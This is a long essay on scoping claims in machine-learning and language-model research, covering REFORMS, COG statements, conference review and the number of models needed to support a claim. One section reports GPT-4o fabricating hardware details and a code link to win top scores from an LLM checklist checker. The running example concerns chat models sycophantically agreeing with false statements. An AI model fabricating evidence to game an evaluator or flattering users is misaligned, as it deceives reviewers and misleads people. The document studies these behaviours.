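The AI Snake Oil post *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* separates errors of execution from errors of interpretation. Leakage is an error of execution, and the post's example is a paper that claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy. Calling a model ready for clinics when it has worked only under the conditions of one test is an error of interpretation, because it overstates where the model works even if the accuracy figure is right. COG statements address only errors of interpretation, because their authors assume the finding is correct for the sample.

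### Evidence of use

Nobody appears to have studied completed REFORMS forms, so there is no evidence on whether authors answer the scope questions well or whether the form changes what they claim. No journal seems to require the form, and the project's website, *REFORMS*, doesn't name one that does. The only completed form that is easy to find is the Obermeyer form, which the designers wrote. Some authors may have attached completed forms to their papers as supplements, which a search could easily miss.

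People who write guidelines know about *REFORMS*. The EQUATOR Network, which collects reporting guidelines for health research, lists it in its library, and *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), a guideline for using language models in health economics, includes it in a table of existing guidelines. Neither listing shows that researchers use the checklist.

Competition from other checklists is one likely reason for the low uptake. Nature has its own *Machine Learning Checklist*, and psychologists have one in *Ensuring Transparency and Trust in Supervised-Machine-Learning Studies*. All the journals of JMIR Publications, which specialises in digital health, have adopted a form called CREMLS, according to *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Models (CREMLS)*. REFORMS is meant for every field, but a medical editor may see little reason to prefer it to a form designed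 for medicine.

Researchers have at least scored papers against CREMLS. In *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis*, they found that 98% of the studies reported internal validation, which tests a model on patients similar to those in its training data. None gave the information needed to detect data shift, which happens when new patients differ from those in the training data, so a hospital could not learn from these papers how to notice that its own patients were too different.

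The length of REFORMS is an obvious drawback, although published criticism of it is hard to find. It has twice as many questions as the NeurIPS checklist, and many require more than a page number as an answer. Kapoor and colleagues want authors to complete it in addition to any form their field already requires. They admit in *REFORMS* that this "might seem burdensome" but consider it necessary because reproducibility errors recur across fields. Editors who care mainly about scope could start with the six questions above and the three on leakage.

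### Could it serve a paper about language models?

Kapoor and colleagues call foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots) a "grey area" and let authors and referees decide whether the checklist is useful.

The form suits studies that use a language model to measure something. If political scientists use one to find clickbait in campaign emails, their claim is about emails. They can name the emails they sampled and the elections they want to generalize to, and they can check the model's labels against labels made by people.

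In the four-model study, the models are what the claim is about, and the questions fit less well:

- **Item 1a** still works. The population could be chat models trained on human approval ratings, answering single messages in English.
- **Items 3b and 3g** are about a dataset. The authors could describe their 500 prompts and forget that they also sampled four models, so they should answer both items twice. For the models, 3g is hard to answer, because there is no complete list of chat models to compare the four with, and future ones can't be on any list.
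- **Items 8a and 8b** need little change. A test on a third family would be evidence for 8a, and models trained to correct users would be an answer to 8b.
- **Module 6** may be impossible to complete. Only the developers of a closed model know whether its training data included the test questions. If the 500 false statements came from a well-known list of misconceptions, the models may have learned to correct exactly those. Leakage would then make the models look less agreeable than they are.

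Newer forms fit such studies better in some respects. GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural science that accompanies *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), explicitly covers research in which a language model is the object of study. But its heading "Scope of LLM use" could mislead authors because it refers to the stages of a project in which they used a model, not how far their findings generalize.

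Michaelov and colleagues have proposed a checklist whose first question is whether any main claim would "state, imply, or depend on" the generalizability of a model's behaviour. The answer can be "No" for a paper that claims only that a model did something once, but it would have to be "Yes" for the four-model study. This question would catch an implied generalization that authors might overlook in REFORMS, where they could write "four chat models" under item 1a and leave the abstract unchanged. Once they had answered "Yes", item 1a would make them name the population.

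For the details of that population, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends discussing limits across model versions, model families, kinds of prompts and dates of data collection. These could serve as four parts of item 1a, which otherwise lets authors name the models and omit the rest.

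## Writing a generality statement for a language model study

No form in machine learning covers every part of a generality statement, so authors have to fill some gaps themselves. In the table below, "required" means that a form has a question or heading for the part, "suggested" means that the guidance mentions the part or something close to it, and "absent" means that neither applies.

| Part of the statement | COG statement | NeurIPS checklist | ACL limitations section and checklist | Broader-impact statement | Model card | REFORMS |
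|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | Required | Suggested | Suggested | Absent | Suggested | Required |
| Justification | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Suggested | Required |
| Conditions to preserve | Required | Suggested | Suggested | Absent | Suggested | Absent |
| Where it should fail | Required | Suggested | Suggested | Absent | Required | Required |
| Date | Required | Suggested (version only) | Suggested (version only) | Absent | Required | Required |

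"Required" doesn't mean that anyone enforces the form.

Some of the cells are judgement calls. NeurIPS is marked "suggested" for conditions to preserve because authors should state the assumptions their results depend on. They should also give all the details another team would need to reproduce an experiment, but a full list doesn't show which details matter. The ACL column is the same, partly because ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* drew on the 2021 NeurIPS form. In the model card template by Mitchell and colleagues, the intended uses are close to a target population and the reasons for choosing the test data are close to a justification, but they apply to a product rather than a finding.

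NeurIPS and ACL authors therefore have to add a justification and a test date without prompting, and turn the suggestions into definite statements. Authors who complete REFORMS need to add only the conditions to preserve.

### A procedure in five steps

1. **List what the study sampled.** The list should include the exact model versions, the settings, the wording and language of the prompts, the number of answers per prompt, and the first and last test dates. Authors should also note what their cases have in common, such as a developer or an opening phrase.
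2. **Name the target population.** Authors do this separately for models, prompts, settings and dates. Another team should be able to tell whether a new case belongs. "Advanced models" fails this test, while "chat models trained on human approval ratings" passes it if developers publish how they trained their models.
3. **Give a reason for each extension.** Authors label each reason as evidence or theory. If they don't extend the claim in some respect, they need no reason there.
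4. **Say where the result should fail.** Authors name a kind of case and what they expect to happen in it. If they have no expectation, they say so, because "we make no prediction" and "we expect the opposite" mean different things to someone planning a replication.
5. **Rewrite the title and abstract.** This comes last because authors often find in steps 2 and 3 that they can't defend their original noun.

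Suppose that the prompts in the four-model study covered ten subjects, such as history and sport, and that every model agreed with most of the false statements in each subject. Steps 1 to 3 might then produce the following table.

| | Tested sample | Target population | Reason for the extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Four chat models from two families | Chat models trained on human approval ratings | Theory: people tend to approve of being agreed with |
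| Prompts | 500 false statements in English on ten subjects, all opening with "I'm pretty sure that" | False statements in English on everyday subjects by users who sound confident | Evidence: the result was the same in all ten subjects |
| Settings | Single messages, default settings | The same | None needed |
| Dates | March 2026 | Models released by the end of 2026 | Theory: training methods will probably not change completely in nine months |

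The evidence about subjects is stronger than the theory about models, but none of the ten subjects was health. The generality statement should therefore exclude medical questions, or any claim about them should be identified as a guess.

For step 3, authors may find it useful to summarise their evidence with the "evaluation card" from *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022). On the card, authors mark what kind of generalisation each experiment tested, such as generalisation to new languages, tasks or subject areas. They also record why they ran the test, how the data changed, where the new data came from, and at which stage of training or testing the change occurred.

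The card from Hupkes and colleagues concerns whether a model can handle data unlike its training data, while a generality statement concerns whether a finding holds for untested models. The card has no row for the number or choice of models, so a team could complete it after testing only one model and have no evidence about any other.

### What carries over badly from psychology

Simons, Shoda and Lindsay wrote *Constraints on Generality (COG)* for researchers who can recruit hundreds of people from a population of millions. Researchers who study language models have far fewer models to choose from. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), a set of experiments on memory, tested six models.

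Whether six models are enough depends on how much the models differ. In that study, differences between models accounted for 49% of the variation in how accurately they recognised earlier material and 36% of the variation in one kind of hallucination, but only 4% of the variation in ratings of how related two things were. When this share is high, adding more prompts does little to improve an estimate for models in general. The paper therefore describes its conclusions about memory format and hallucinations as specific to the six tested designs, and adds that a more precise estimate for the whole population would need many more designs. An author could state the same limits in one sentence.

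Another problem is that researchers often choose models for convenience, because they are popular, cheap or easy to reach through an API. Psychologists who recruit their own students do something similar, but they can at least compare the students with census figures. There is no census of chat models, so researchers can't easily show that their sample resembles the population in size, age or training method. *REFORMS* cites a distinction between two uses of a sample that isn't representative. It can still be good enough for comparisons within the sample, such as whether the same four models agree more often with confident users than with hesitant ones, but it is much less suitable for estimating how common something is elsewhere.

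Models also come in families, whereas participants in a psychology experiment are usually unrelated. The statistical analysis in *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual models, therefore gives each family its own baseline accuracy and its own rate of improvement with size. Otherwise the analysis would count related models as independent evidence, and the confidence intervals would be too narrow. This requires a fair number of families. With only two, as in the four-model study, researchers can't measure how much families vary, so they have to assume a value for that variation.

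Finally, the population of models changes quickly. Michaelov and colleagues mention three versions of GPT-4o, dated May, August and November 2024. A psychologist who repeats a study of adults after two years can usually assume that adults are much the same, but someone who repeats a study of chat models may find that none of the original models is still available and that most of the new ones were trained differently.

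Researchers can keep an exact copy of an open-weight model, so a second team can test the same model in its original state. This is an advantage over human participants, who may remember the first experiment.

### Three questions about the tested models

Authors need to know what they tested before they generalize to other models. Michaelov and colleagues proposed a checklist for this in March 2026. It covers pretrained models, by which they mean models that someone other than the paper's authors trained. The right-hand column shows possible answers for the four-model study, assuming all four models are closed.

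| Question | What authors need for a "yes" | Answer for the four-model study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do the main results or claims depend on a model's behaviour being generalizable? | Any claim that goes beyond what a system did on one occasion, even by implication | Yes. We make a prediction about other chat models. |
| 2. Is each system "clearly identified, known to be stable, and available for external validation"? | Enough information for a reader to use an identical version | No. The providers may change or withdraw these versions. We chose them because many people use them. |
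| 3. Is there enough information about each system to support the claim? | This depends on the claim | Only in part. The models' answers are enough to count agreement, but not to explain it. |

If the answer to the second question is "no", the paper must give a strong justification. Michaelov and colleagues accept the justification in the table if the research is about how people interact with widely used products. They advise other researchers to use an open-weight model whenever possible.

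#### The versioning problem

A closed model's behaviour can change under the same name when the provider updates it, as in the prime-number test mentioned earlier. Some products also adapt to each user's past conversations, so two researchers may get different behaviour on the same day. The same model can also give different answers on different hardware, or after the provider rounds its parameters to save memory.

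Providers could solve much of this problem by letting users choose an exact version and promising lasting access to it. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that offered this with the necessary assurances. Authors can report the approximate version and test date, but this helps mainly by showing readers when they should definitely not assume the same behaviour.

Authors who use an open-weight model should give a link and a download date, and report their hardware and software. They should store a copy of the model, because open models can also change or disappear from the web.

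#### The credit assignment problem

The credit assignment problem, described earlier, is that outsiders can't tell which part of a closed product caused a behaviour. Michaelov and colleagues cite a system that did better at arithmetic than the language model inside it because it could use a calculator. If the calculator had been hidden, researchers might have attributed the better results to the language model.

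This is a serious problem for the four-model study because its argument for generalizing depends on why the models agree with users. The authors expect the same of other models because developers train them on approval ratings. But the agreement could come from a hidden instruction to be friendly, which other providers might not use. Michaelov and colleagues know of no reliable remedy for closed models. If the versioning problem were solved, authors could make claims about whole commercial products, but they still couldn't explain why the products behave as they do.

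The four-model study could get around this by adding a few open-weight chat models and running them without hidden instructions. If those models also agreed with false statements, hidden instructions couldn't be the whole explanation. If they didn't, the study would have found an important limit before a critic did.

#### What counts as enough information

Closed models usually provide only text, but researchers often need the probabilities that a model assigns to different texts. To test whether a model has learned grammar, for instance, they can check whether it gives a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one. With a closed model, they have to ask the model which sentence is correct. This is a different task, and it may favour larger models and models trained more on answering questions.

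The information required therefore depends on the claim. Text output may be enough to support a benchmark score. It is enough to support a claim about a general tendency or bias only if the analysis is very careful and has a strong basis in theory. Most such claims also require probabilities and perhaps details of the training data. The four-model study claims a general tendency. Its percentages are defensible, but it should describe the role of approval ratings as a hypothesis.

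#### The exemption for existence proofs

Authors who claim only that a system did something once (an existence proof) can answer "no" to the first question and skip the other two. Such a result can still be important. If a chat product once gave a user dangerous instructions, the provider may need to act immediately, even if no one can reproduce the conversation. Papers are also exempt if they use a model only to suggest solutions that the authors check in another way, as when a mathematician verifies a proof that a model produced.

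The exemption covers "On 3 March, a chat product agreed that the Moon is larger than the Earth", but it no longer applies once authors add an expectation, such as "The product tends to agree with false statements".

A generality statement can fill a gap in the checklist. A team that tests one open-weight model, keeps a copy and publishes every detail could answer "yes" to all three questions and still make a claim about "language models" in its abstract. The second and third questions cover which model the team tested, but not which other models it represents.

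### How much four models can support

Suppose the four models agreed with 410, 390, 310 and 290 of the 500 false statements, again 70% overall. Each model agreed more than half the time, so the authors count all four as showing the effect. They want to know what share of all chat models would show it.

Imagine that they had drawn the four at random from a complete list of chat models. If a share *p* of the models on the list show the effect, the chance that four out of four will show it is *p*⁴. With a share of 40%, the chance would be only 2.6%, so the result would be surprising. The 95% lower bound is the share at which the chance is exactly 5%:

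*p*⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

A result of four out of four is therefore compatible with an effect that only 47% of chat models show. The 47% is the lower limit of a one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which ACL Rolling Review suggests for results such as accuracy. A two-sided 95% interval would start at 40%.

The models aren't independent, however. Assume a correlation of 0.8 between two models in the same family, where 0 means that one model's result gives no information about the other's and 1 means that they always match. The usual correction for groups of related cases is to divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of models per family and *r* is the correlation:

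4 / (1 + (2 − 1) × 0.8) = 4 / 1.8 ≈ 2.2

The four models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Replacing 4 with 2.2 in the first formula gives 0.05^(1/2.2), or about 26%. A direct calculation for two pairs with this correlation, which doesn't require a fractional number of models, also gives 26%.

| Models tested, all showing the effect | Effective sample size | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
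| One model | 1 | 5% |
| Two families of two, correlation 1 | 2 | 22% |
| Two families of two, correlation 0.8 | 2.2 | 26% |
| Two families of two, correlation 0.5 | 2.7 | 33% |
| Four unrelated models | 4 | 47% |
| Five unrelated models | 5 | 55% |
| Fourteen unrelated models | 14 | 81% |

The authors shouldn't publish any of these bounds as an estimate for chat models. The formula works only if every model on the list had the same chance of selection, but the authors picked four that they knew and could use. Famous models may be more agreeable than obscure ones because their developers have collected more ratings from users, or less agreeable because journalists have complained about flattery. A lower bound accounts only for chance in a random draw, so it doesn't correct for a biased choice of models.

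The authors also have no complete list of models to sample from, and they can't sample models that don't exist yet. The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, and changing it moves the bound anywhere from 22% to 47%. Models from different developers may also resemble each other, for example because their training data includes many of the same websites, which would make the effective sample even smaller.

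The calculation still helps in wording the claim. Even if the four models were unrelated and randomly drawn, the results couldn't rule out that most chat models lack the effect. A claim about "most chat models" therefore has to rest on theory or on other people's evidence. The table can also help researchers plan a study, since testing one model from each of four families would give a higher bound than testing two from each of two families, with the same number of tests.

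### The finished statement for the four-model study

The authors could put this in their discussion section:

> In March 2026, four chat models from two developers agreed with 58% to 82% of 500 false statements. We expect other chat models trained on human approval ratings and released by the end of 2026 to agree with more than half of such statements. This prediction is theoretical. People tend to approve of being agreed with, so training on their approval should encourage agreement, but we have not tested other models or ruled out hidden instructions as the cause. A replication should use single messages in English from a user who sounds confident, with default settings and new conversations without memory of earlier ones. We do not expect the subject to matter, but we did not test medical statements and make no prediction about them. We expect models trained to correct users to agree with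 fewer than half of the statements. We make no prediction for long conversations or for language models not trained for conversation. We know of no other features of the models, prompts or settings that affect the result.

The statement is a little shorter than the shortest of the three sample COG statements in psychology. It leaves out the 26% because readers might mistake that figure for a measurement. Another team could prove the prediction wrong by finding several chat models that were trained on approval ratings and usually correct their users.

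The authors then need to change the parts of the paper that most people read:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Language Models Agree with Users' Mistakes | Four Chat Models Agreed with Most False Statements by Confident Users |
| Abstract | Language models agree with users' mistakes. | In March 2026, four chat models from two developers agreed with 58% to 82% of 500 false statements. We argue that other chat models trained on human approval ratings will behave similarly. |

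The new title is less exciting, and some authors will hate it. They could shorten it to "Chat Models That Agree with False Statements", which doesn't imply that all chat models do so.

### A real limitations paragraph, recast

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, tested whether a model that has learned to avoid something can also list what it avoids. Agarwal used two methods to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of recipes. In the first, the model imitated recipes in which other ingredients had replaced the banned ones. In the second, it earned a higher reward the fewer of the five it used.

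Agarwal then asked about 100 dishes that weren't in the training data. The results for the trained models are averages over three training runs:

| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that left out all five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Descriptions of a professional chef's recipe that included at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Banned ingredients the model listed as ones it would avoid, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

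The trained models obeyed the ban but hardly ever listed it. The untrained model's score of 0.48 should be read with care, because that model had no ban to report and just happened to name some of the five. So the low scores after training are more informative than the drop from 0.48.

Agarwal's limitations section begins its discussion of generalization with "One model (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct), five constraints, one domain". It adds that nobody has tested the result at other model sizes, with more constraints or in domains other than recipes. This is an honest and specific description of the tested sample, but it makes no prediction about other settings. Agarwal separately warns that the result may not extend to safety rules, which developers train models to follow using very different data and at a different scale.

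Elsewhere the wording is broader. The abstract names the model, but the title refers to "language models". In the conclusion, Agarwal recalls asking whether language models can still report the constraints they acquire in training and answers that "they do not", based on evidence from one model. Even if Agarwal had drawn that model at random, one model out of one would give a lower bound of 5% under the calculation above, so a wider claim must rest almost entirely on theory.

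The paper contains the material for such a theory. Agarwal suggests that the model learned to suppress five words no matter who was supposed to be speaking, rather than learning a rule about its own cooking. That would explain why it also left the ingredients out when describing a chef's recipe. If this is right, other models should do the same when training discourages particular words regardless of context.

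In a further experiment, Agarwal added 20 examples in which the model named all five banned ingredients, about 2% of the training data for the imitation method, and the score for listing them stayed at 0.16. In another, the reward depended on whether the question was about the model or a chef. The model kept naming the ingredients but also kept using them, and only about 3% of its answers left out all five. Because the model never learned to obey the context-dependent rule, this experiment can't show whether a model that does obey such a rule could also report it.

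A generality statement based on all this might read:

> We trained one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (downloaded on [date]), to avoid five ingredients in recipes. The trained model rarely listed them when asked what it avoids. This held in three training runs with each of two methods, and for 100 new dishes, some from cuisines that were rare in training. We expect the same in other chat models of about this size when training discourages particular words regardless of who is speaking. We expect this on theoretical grounds, because such training seems to suppress the words everywhere, including in a list of things to avoid. We have not tested other models, constraints or subjects. A replication should not mention the ban in the training prompts and should use our wording when asking for the list. We tried only one wording, and when we asked the model which ingredients it would use, its answers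 matched its recipes 88% of the time. We expect models to list more of the banned items if a large part of the training data names them as things to avoid, though twenty such examples were not enough. We make no prediction for much larger models or for safety rules.

The second paragraph of the statement and the prediction about more training examples are additions, since Agarwal doesn't say where else the result should hold. An author who didn't want to defend them could cut both. That would leave a claim about a single model, which is respectable, especially since anyone can download the model and check the claim.

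Agarwal's comparison of the two training methods needs a narrower claim. The imitation method went through 900 dishes three times, while the reward method went through 300 dishes once. The model listed fewer ingredients after the reward method, but this may depend on the amount of training as well as the method. A replication testing the difference would have to keep each method's amount of training the same as in the original, or vary it on purpose.

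The title and conclusion should change with or without the prediction. The title "Trained to Avoid Five Ingredients, Llama 3.1 8B Rarely Lists Them" would match the evidence, and "they do not" in the conclusion could become "this model did not".

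## Checking a stated scope as a reviewer or organiser

A reviewer can check the scope of a claim in a few minutes. Conference organisers and journal editors influence how often reviewers do this, because they write the review form and decide what authors must do when a reviewer objects.

### Four steps for a reviewer

1. Copy out the broadest sentence in the title or abstract. It is often a short one in the present tense, with a bare plural such as "language models".
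2. List what the authors tested, including versions, prompts, settings and dates. The method section is the best source, because a limitations section contains only what the authors chose to admit.
3. Find the passage that bridges the two. It should give a reason to expect the result in cases the authors didn't test. "We tested only four models" isn't a bridge, because it just repeats the list from step 2.
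4. If the passage is missing or weak, ask for evidence or a narrower sentence. The reviewer should offer both options and say that either would be enough.

For the first draft of the four-model study, the reviewer might write:

> The abstract says that "language models agree with users' mistakes". The experiments cover four chat models from two developers, and I found no argument for extending the result to others. Could you either name a wider group of models and explain why you expect the same result there, or change the sentence to "four chat models from two developers agreed with most of 500 false statements"? Either change would resolve this point, so you do not need to test a fifth model.

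The last sentence of the comment matters because many reviewers ask for more experiments by habit. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of record-breaking performance, warns that requests to "add more baselines" can push authors to chase leaderboard rankings instead of explaining their contribution. It recommends asking the simpler question of whether a claim's wording accurately reflects the reported statistics. Reviewers can answer this without new experiments. For instance, authors shouldn't write that a method "significantly outperforms" its competitors if it does worse than them on a substantial share of tasks.

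Step 3 requires the most judgement. A reply that all chat models have a similar architecture would be weak, because models trained to correct users have the same architecture. The argument about human approval ratings is better because it explains why some models would agree with users and others wouldn't. Reviewers can test any bridging argument by asking whether it would apply equally well to cases where the result probably fails.

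Reviewers can use the scale in *RIGOURATE* (2026), which describes a system for scoring exaggeration in abstracts and introductions. A claim is overstated if the paper's evidence doesn't justify it, partially overstated if only some of its parts have support, and well-stated if the methods, results and reasoning fully support it. "Language models agree with users' mistakes" is partially overstated, because the authors observed agreement, but only in four models. A claim that goes beyond the tests can still be well-stated, because the definition includes reasoning.

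### What three venues let a reviewer do

The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) judges papers mainly on whether the evidence supports the claims. The table compares it with the NeurIPS main track and Psychological Science.

| | NeurIPS main track, 2026 | TMLR | Psychological Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of the claims | Whether they are well supported, as part of the quality score | A yes-or-no question about whether the evidence supports them | Whether the conclusions are well calibrated to the evidence and research design |
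| How authors can respond | In writing, without revising the paper during review | By adding evidence or reducing the claims | By revising, if the editor invites them to |
| Stated risk of overclaiming | None specific to overclaiming | Rejection if the answer stays "no" | Rejection, possibly before review |
| Admitted limitations | Reviewers should generally reward them | Not mentioned in the criteria or review form | Authors must be frank, and the main ones belong in the abstract |

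NeurIPS reviewers can use the authors' checklist when writing their reviews. According to the NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026), they should also suggest improvements to an inadequate discussion of limitations, and they are strongly encouraged to say what would raise or lower their score. A reviewer can therefore make a narrower abstract an explicit condition for a higher score. The area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews, can make the same request in the initial meta-review, which lists the questions authors most need to answer.

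NeurIPS authors can't upload a new version until after acceptance. They can reply to each review in up to 10,000 characters, and may include new results, but they can only promise to narrow the abstract. The reviewer should therefore ask them to put the exact new sentence in their reply. NeurIPS publishes the reviews and discussion of accepted papers, so anyone can check whether the sentence made it into the final version, though the handbook doesn't specifically assign anyone to do this.

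TMLR gives reviewers more direct control. Its *Acceptance Criteria* state that authors should address any gap between claims and evidence, and can do so by reducing their claims or running more experiments. Its *guidelines for reviewers* distinguish requested changes that are critical for acceptance from those that would only improve the paper. Authors can revise the paper during the discussion, so a reviewer can see the new abstract before recommending a decision.

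Narrowing a claim also does less harm to a paper's chances at TMLR than it would elsewhere. The journal doesn't require results to be novel or significant, only that some of its readers would be interested, and reviewers who are unsure should generally assume that they would. TMLR could still reject a paper for lack of interest, and its example is a class report that re-runs published experiments without producing "generalizable insights".

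Psychological Science's *Submission Guidelines* (2026) list "overclaiming or exaggeration" and a mismatch between results and conclusions among the common reasons for desk rejection. The same list includes "narrow scope". This probably means a topic that few psychologists care about, since the journal wants papers of general interest, but an anxious author could read it as a reason to claim more. The abstract must also identify the sample sizes and the populations studied, so editors can do steps 1 and 2 for the participants from the abstract alone.

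### Do reviewers punish candour?

One researcher whom Smith and colleagues interviewed for *REAL ML* disclosed only some known limitations to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Another included three or four per paper, partly for the same reason, and a third worried that a long list would make the research seem less important.

In its 2024 checklist, NeurIPS acknowledged that authors might fear reviewers would use honesty about limitations as grounds for rejection, but warned that it might be worse if reviewers discovered an unacknowledged limitation themselves. It said reviewers would be instructed not to penalise such honesty. The 2026 handbook goes further and says that authors should generally be "rewarded rather than punished" for it.

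However, the scoring scale in the same handbook gives "limited evaluation" as an example of a reason to reject a technically solid paper. If the four-model study discloses that it covers only two families, a reviewer can praise the disclosure and then lower the score for covering only two. This can be fair, because a small sample is a real weakness and the instruction protects authors only from a penalty for disclosing it. But authors who receive a low score can't tell whether the reviewer penalised the disclosure or the small sample.

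Reviewers can check their own motives by asking, as *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) suggests, whether they might have accepted the paper "if the authors had done a worse job". In its example, reviewers should prefer a paper that reports two negative results and a simple idea that improves performance over one that combines three ideas to get the same improvement but doesn't test which of them helped. Reviewers can also ask whether they would have scored a paper higher if the authors had deleted its limitations paragraph.

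Nobody appears to have measured whether admitting limitations lowers a paper's chances of acceptance. The closest evidence from machine learning is in *Are We There Yet?* (2024), which compared reviews with the limitations sections of the same papers. Human reviews overlapped with these sections much less than reviews written by language models did. The overlap was slightly greater for weaker papers. This could be because reviewers turned admissions into reasons to reject, or because weaker papers have more serious limitations. *Are We There Yet?* suggests another explanation, that reviewers of good papers write more about strengths and less about weaknesses.

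Authors may gain little by leaving out a limitation, since reviewers may notice it anyway. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) studied 300 submissions to ICLR 2026 and found that human and language model reviewers both frequently raised concerns about generalizability.

Medical journals provide some evidence that peer review increases candour about limitations. *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations* compared the submitted and published versions of 446 reports of randomized trials from 28 journals. The average number of sentences acknowledging a limitation rose from 2.48 to 3.87. Of the 202 manuscripts that originally mentioned no limitations, 63 mentioned at least one when published. Reviewers or editors evidently wanted more of these sentences. But the study included only published papers, so it can't show whether candid manuscripts were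 more likely to be rejected.

*Limited by our limitations*, an article on medical education research, cites a finding that one of reviewers' top reasons for recommending acceptance is how well authors account for limitations when interpreting their results. This suggests that authors benefit more from adjusting a conclusion than from adding another caveat, though reviewers may not act as they say they do.

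Authors rarely make that adjustment. *All That Glitters Isn't Gold* examined a sample of 300 biomedical papers and found that 219 acknowledged limitations, but 183 of these (84%) did not temper their conclusions as a result. Only 16 of the 300 mentioned a limitation in the abstract. A reviewer who rewards candour should therefore look at the abstract first, because authors can write a long limitations section without narrowing their claims.

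A conference could run an experiment to test whether reviewers penalise papers for admitting their limits. It could ask volunteers to submit two versions of a paper, identical except that one includes a paragraph admitting its limits, and randomly assign reviewers to one or the other. If the version with the paragraph got lower scores, the assurances that reviewers won't penalise such admissions would not be working.

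### A language model that checks the checklist

Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues tried using software for some of this checking at NeurIPS 2024, as they report in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. Authors could volunteer to have GPT-4, a language model, check their draft checklist before submitting their paper. Reviewers never saw the results of these checks.

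For each of the 15 questions, the model received the authors' answer and justification, the NeurIPS guidance and the paper's text. It wrote comments and gave a score of 1 (no problems), 0.5 (minor improvements) or 0 (critical problems). The researchers worried that the model would be too harsh, so they showed authors just one of two ratings for each answer, "no significant concerns" or "needs improvement".

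The assistant processed 234 submissions of 184 papers. Every submission received "needs improvement" on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half received it on 12 or more. A warning this common is of little use for identifying the papers with real problems, although the comments that come with it may still be useful.

#### What authors thought of it

Sixty-three people answered surveys before and after using the assistant. Afterwards, 70% said it was useful, 70% planned to change their paper or checklist, and 67% were keen to use such tools again. Their expectations had been higher, by about 20 percentage points for usefulness and 23 for enthusiasm. They had volunteered for the experiment and chosen to answer an optional survey, so a typical NeurIPS author might be less positive.

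Authors described problems in 52 of the survey responses. The most common were inaccuracy (20) and excessive strictness (14). The model often generated requests for information that was already in the paper. It also misidentified a thought experiment as a real one and generated a request for more details of the setup.

#### What authors changed

Of the 35 authors who described specific changes, 14 planned to improve their checklist justifications and 6 planned to add details about experiments, data or computing. At most two mentioned improving the abstract or introduction, and at most two mentioned the discussion of limitations. The assistant commented on the consistency and precision of claims in 50 submissions, but few authors reported acting on this.

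Authors submitted the same paper twice in 40 cases, and in 39 of these they rewrote at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Longer justifications don't prove the papers improved, and without a control group nobody knows what these authors would have changed anyway.

#### Whether false justifications got through

Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could fool the assistant. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications without changing the papers. It had three attempts, with feedback after each, and then chose the best-scoring version. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions.

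Some of the new justifications were false. GPT-4o invented a description of computer hardware and a placeholder web address for code that didn't exist, and the assistant gave these the top score. The researchers don't report how often this happened, so part of the rise may have come from honest rewording. A conference that screened papers with the assistant would still have rewarded some authors for fabricated justifications.

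An author could do the same for scope by writing "Section 5 explains why we expect this result in other models" when Section 5 contains no such explanation. Human reviewers who turned to Section 5 would notice. Current language models are much more capable than GPT-4 and might notice too, so the error counts from 2024 are a poor guide to how a new assistant would perform. But authors can also use better models to write false justifications. Organisers should repeat the test before relying on any new system.

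#### Later trials

There seems to have been no later trial of an assistant for authors' checklists. The large experiments since then have been about reviewers:

- At ICLR 2025, a language model commented on reviewers' drafts. According to *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), organisers randomly assigned each submission to have none, half or all of its reviews receive feedback, and 18,946 of 44,831 reviews did.
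- At ICML 2026, organisers randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to a conservative or a permissive policy on using language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) compares the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers.
- For 2026, NeurIPS planned an experiment in which every reviewer could use an approved model for some papers and no model for others.

None of these was designed to test whether authors make more accurate claims. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes an approach that might help. It uses language models to build checklists for reviewers from past reviews, favouring points on which reviewers of the same paper agree more often than reviewers of different papers. Organisers could apply this standard to a question about scope, such as whether a paper's abstract overreaches. If two reviewers of the same paper agree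 on the answer no more often than chance, the question is too vague.

### Do mandatory forms change what authors report?

The best evidence comes from biomedicine, where researchers have compared papers written with and without a checklist. Most of this evidence concerns how papers report their methods, but one trial also covered limitations and generalizability.

#### The ARRIVE trial

ARRIVE is a set of guidelines for reporting animal experiments. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested whether a journal could improve reporting by asking authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist. They randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE in 2015 into two groups. Authors in one group had to state the page where they had addressed each item, while those in the other followed the normal procedure. Nobody at the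 journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

PLOS ONE accepted 672 of the papers. Trained assessors, who didn't know which group a paper belonged to, then scored each one on 38 items.

| Result | Checklist requested (332 papers) | Normal procedure (340 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that met every item | 0 | 0 |
| Median share of relevant items met | 39.5% | 36.8% |
| Described how the animals were kept | 74.1% | 52.1% |
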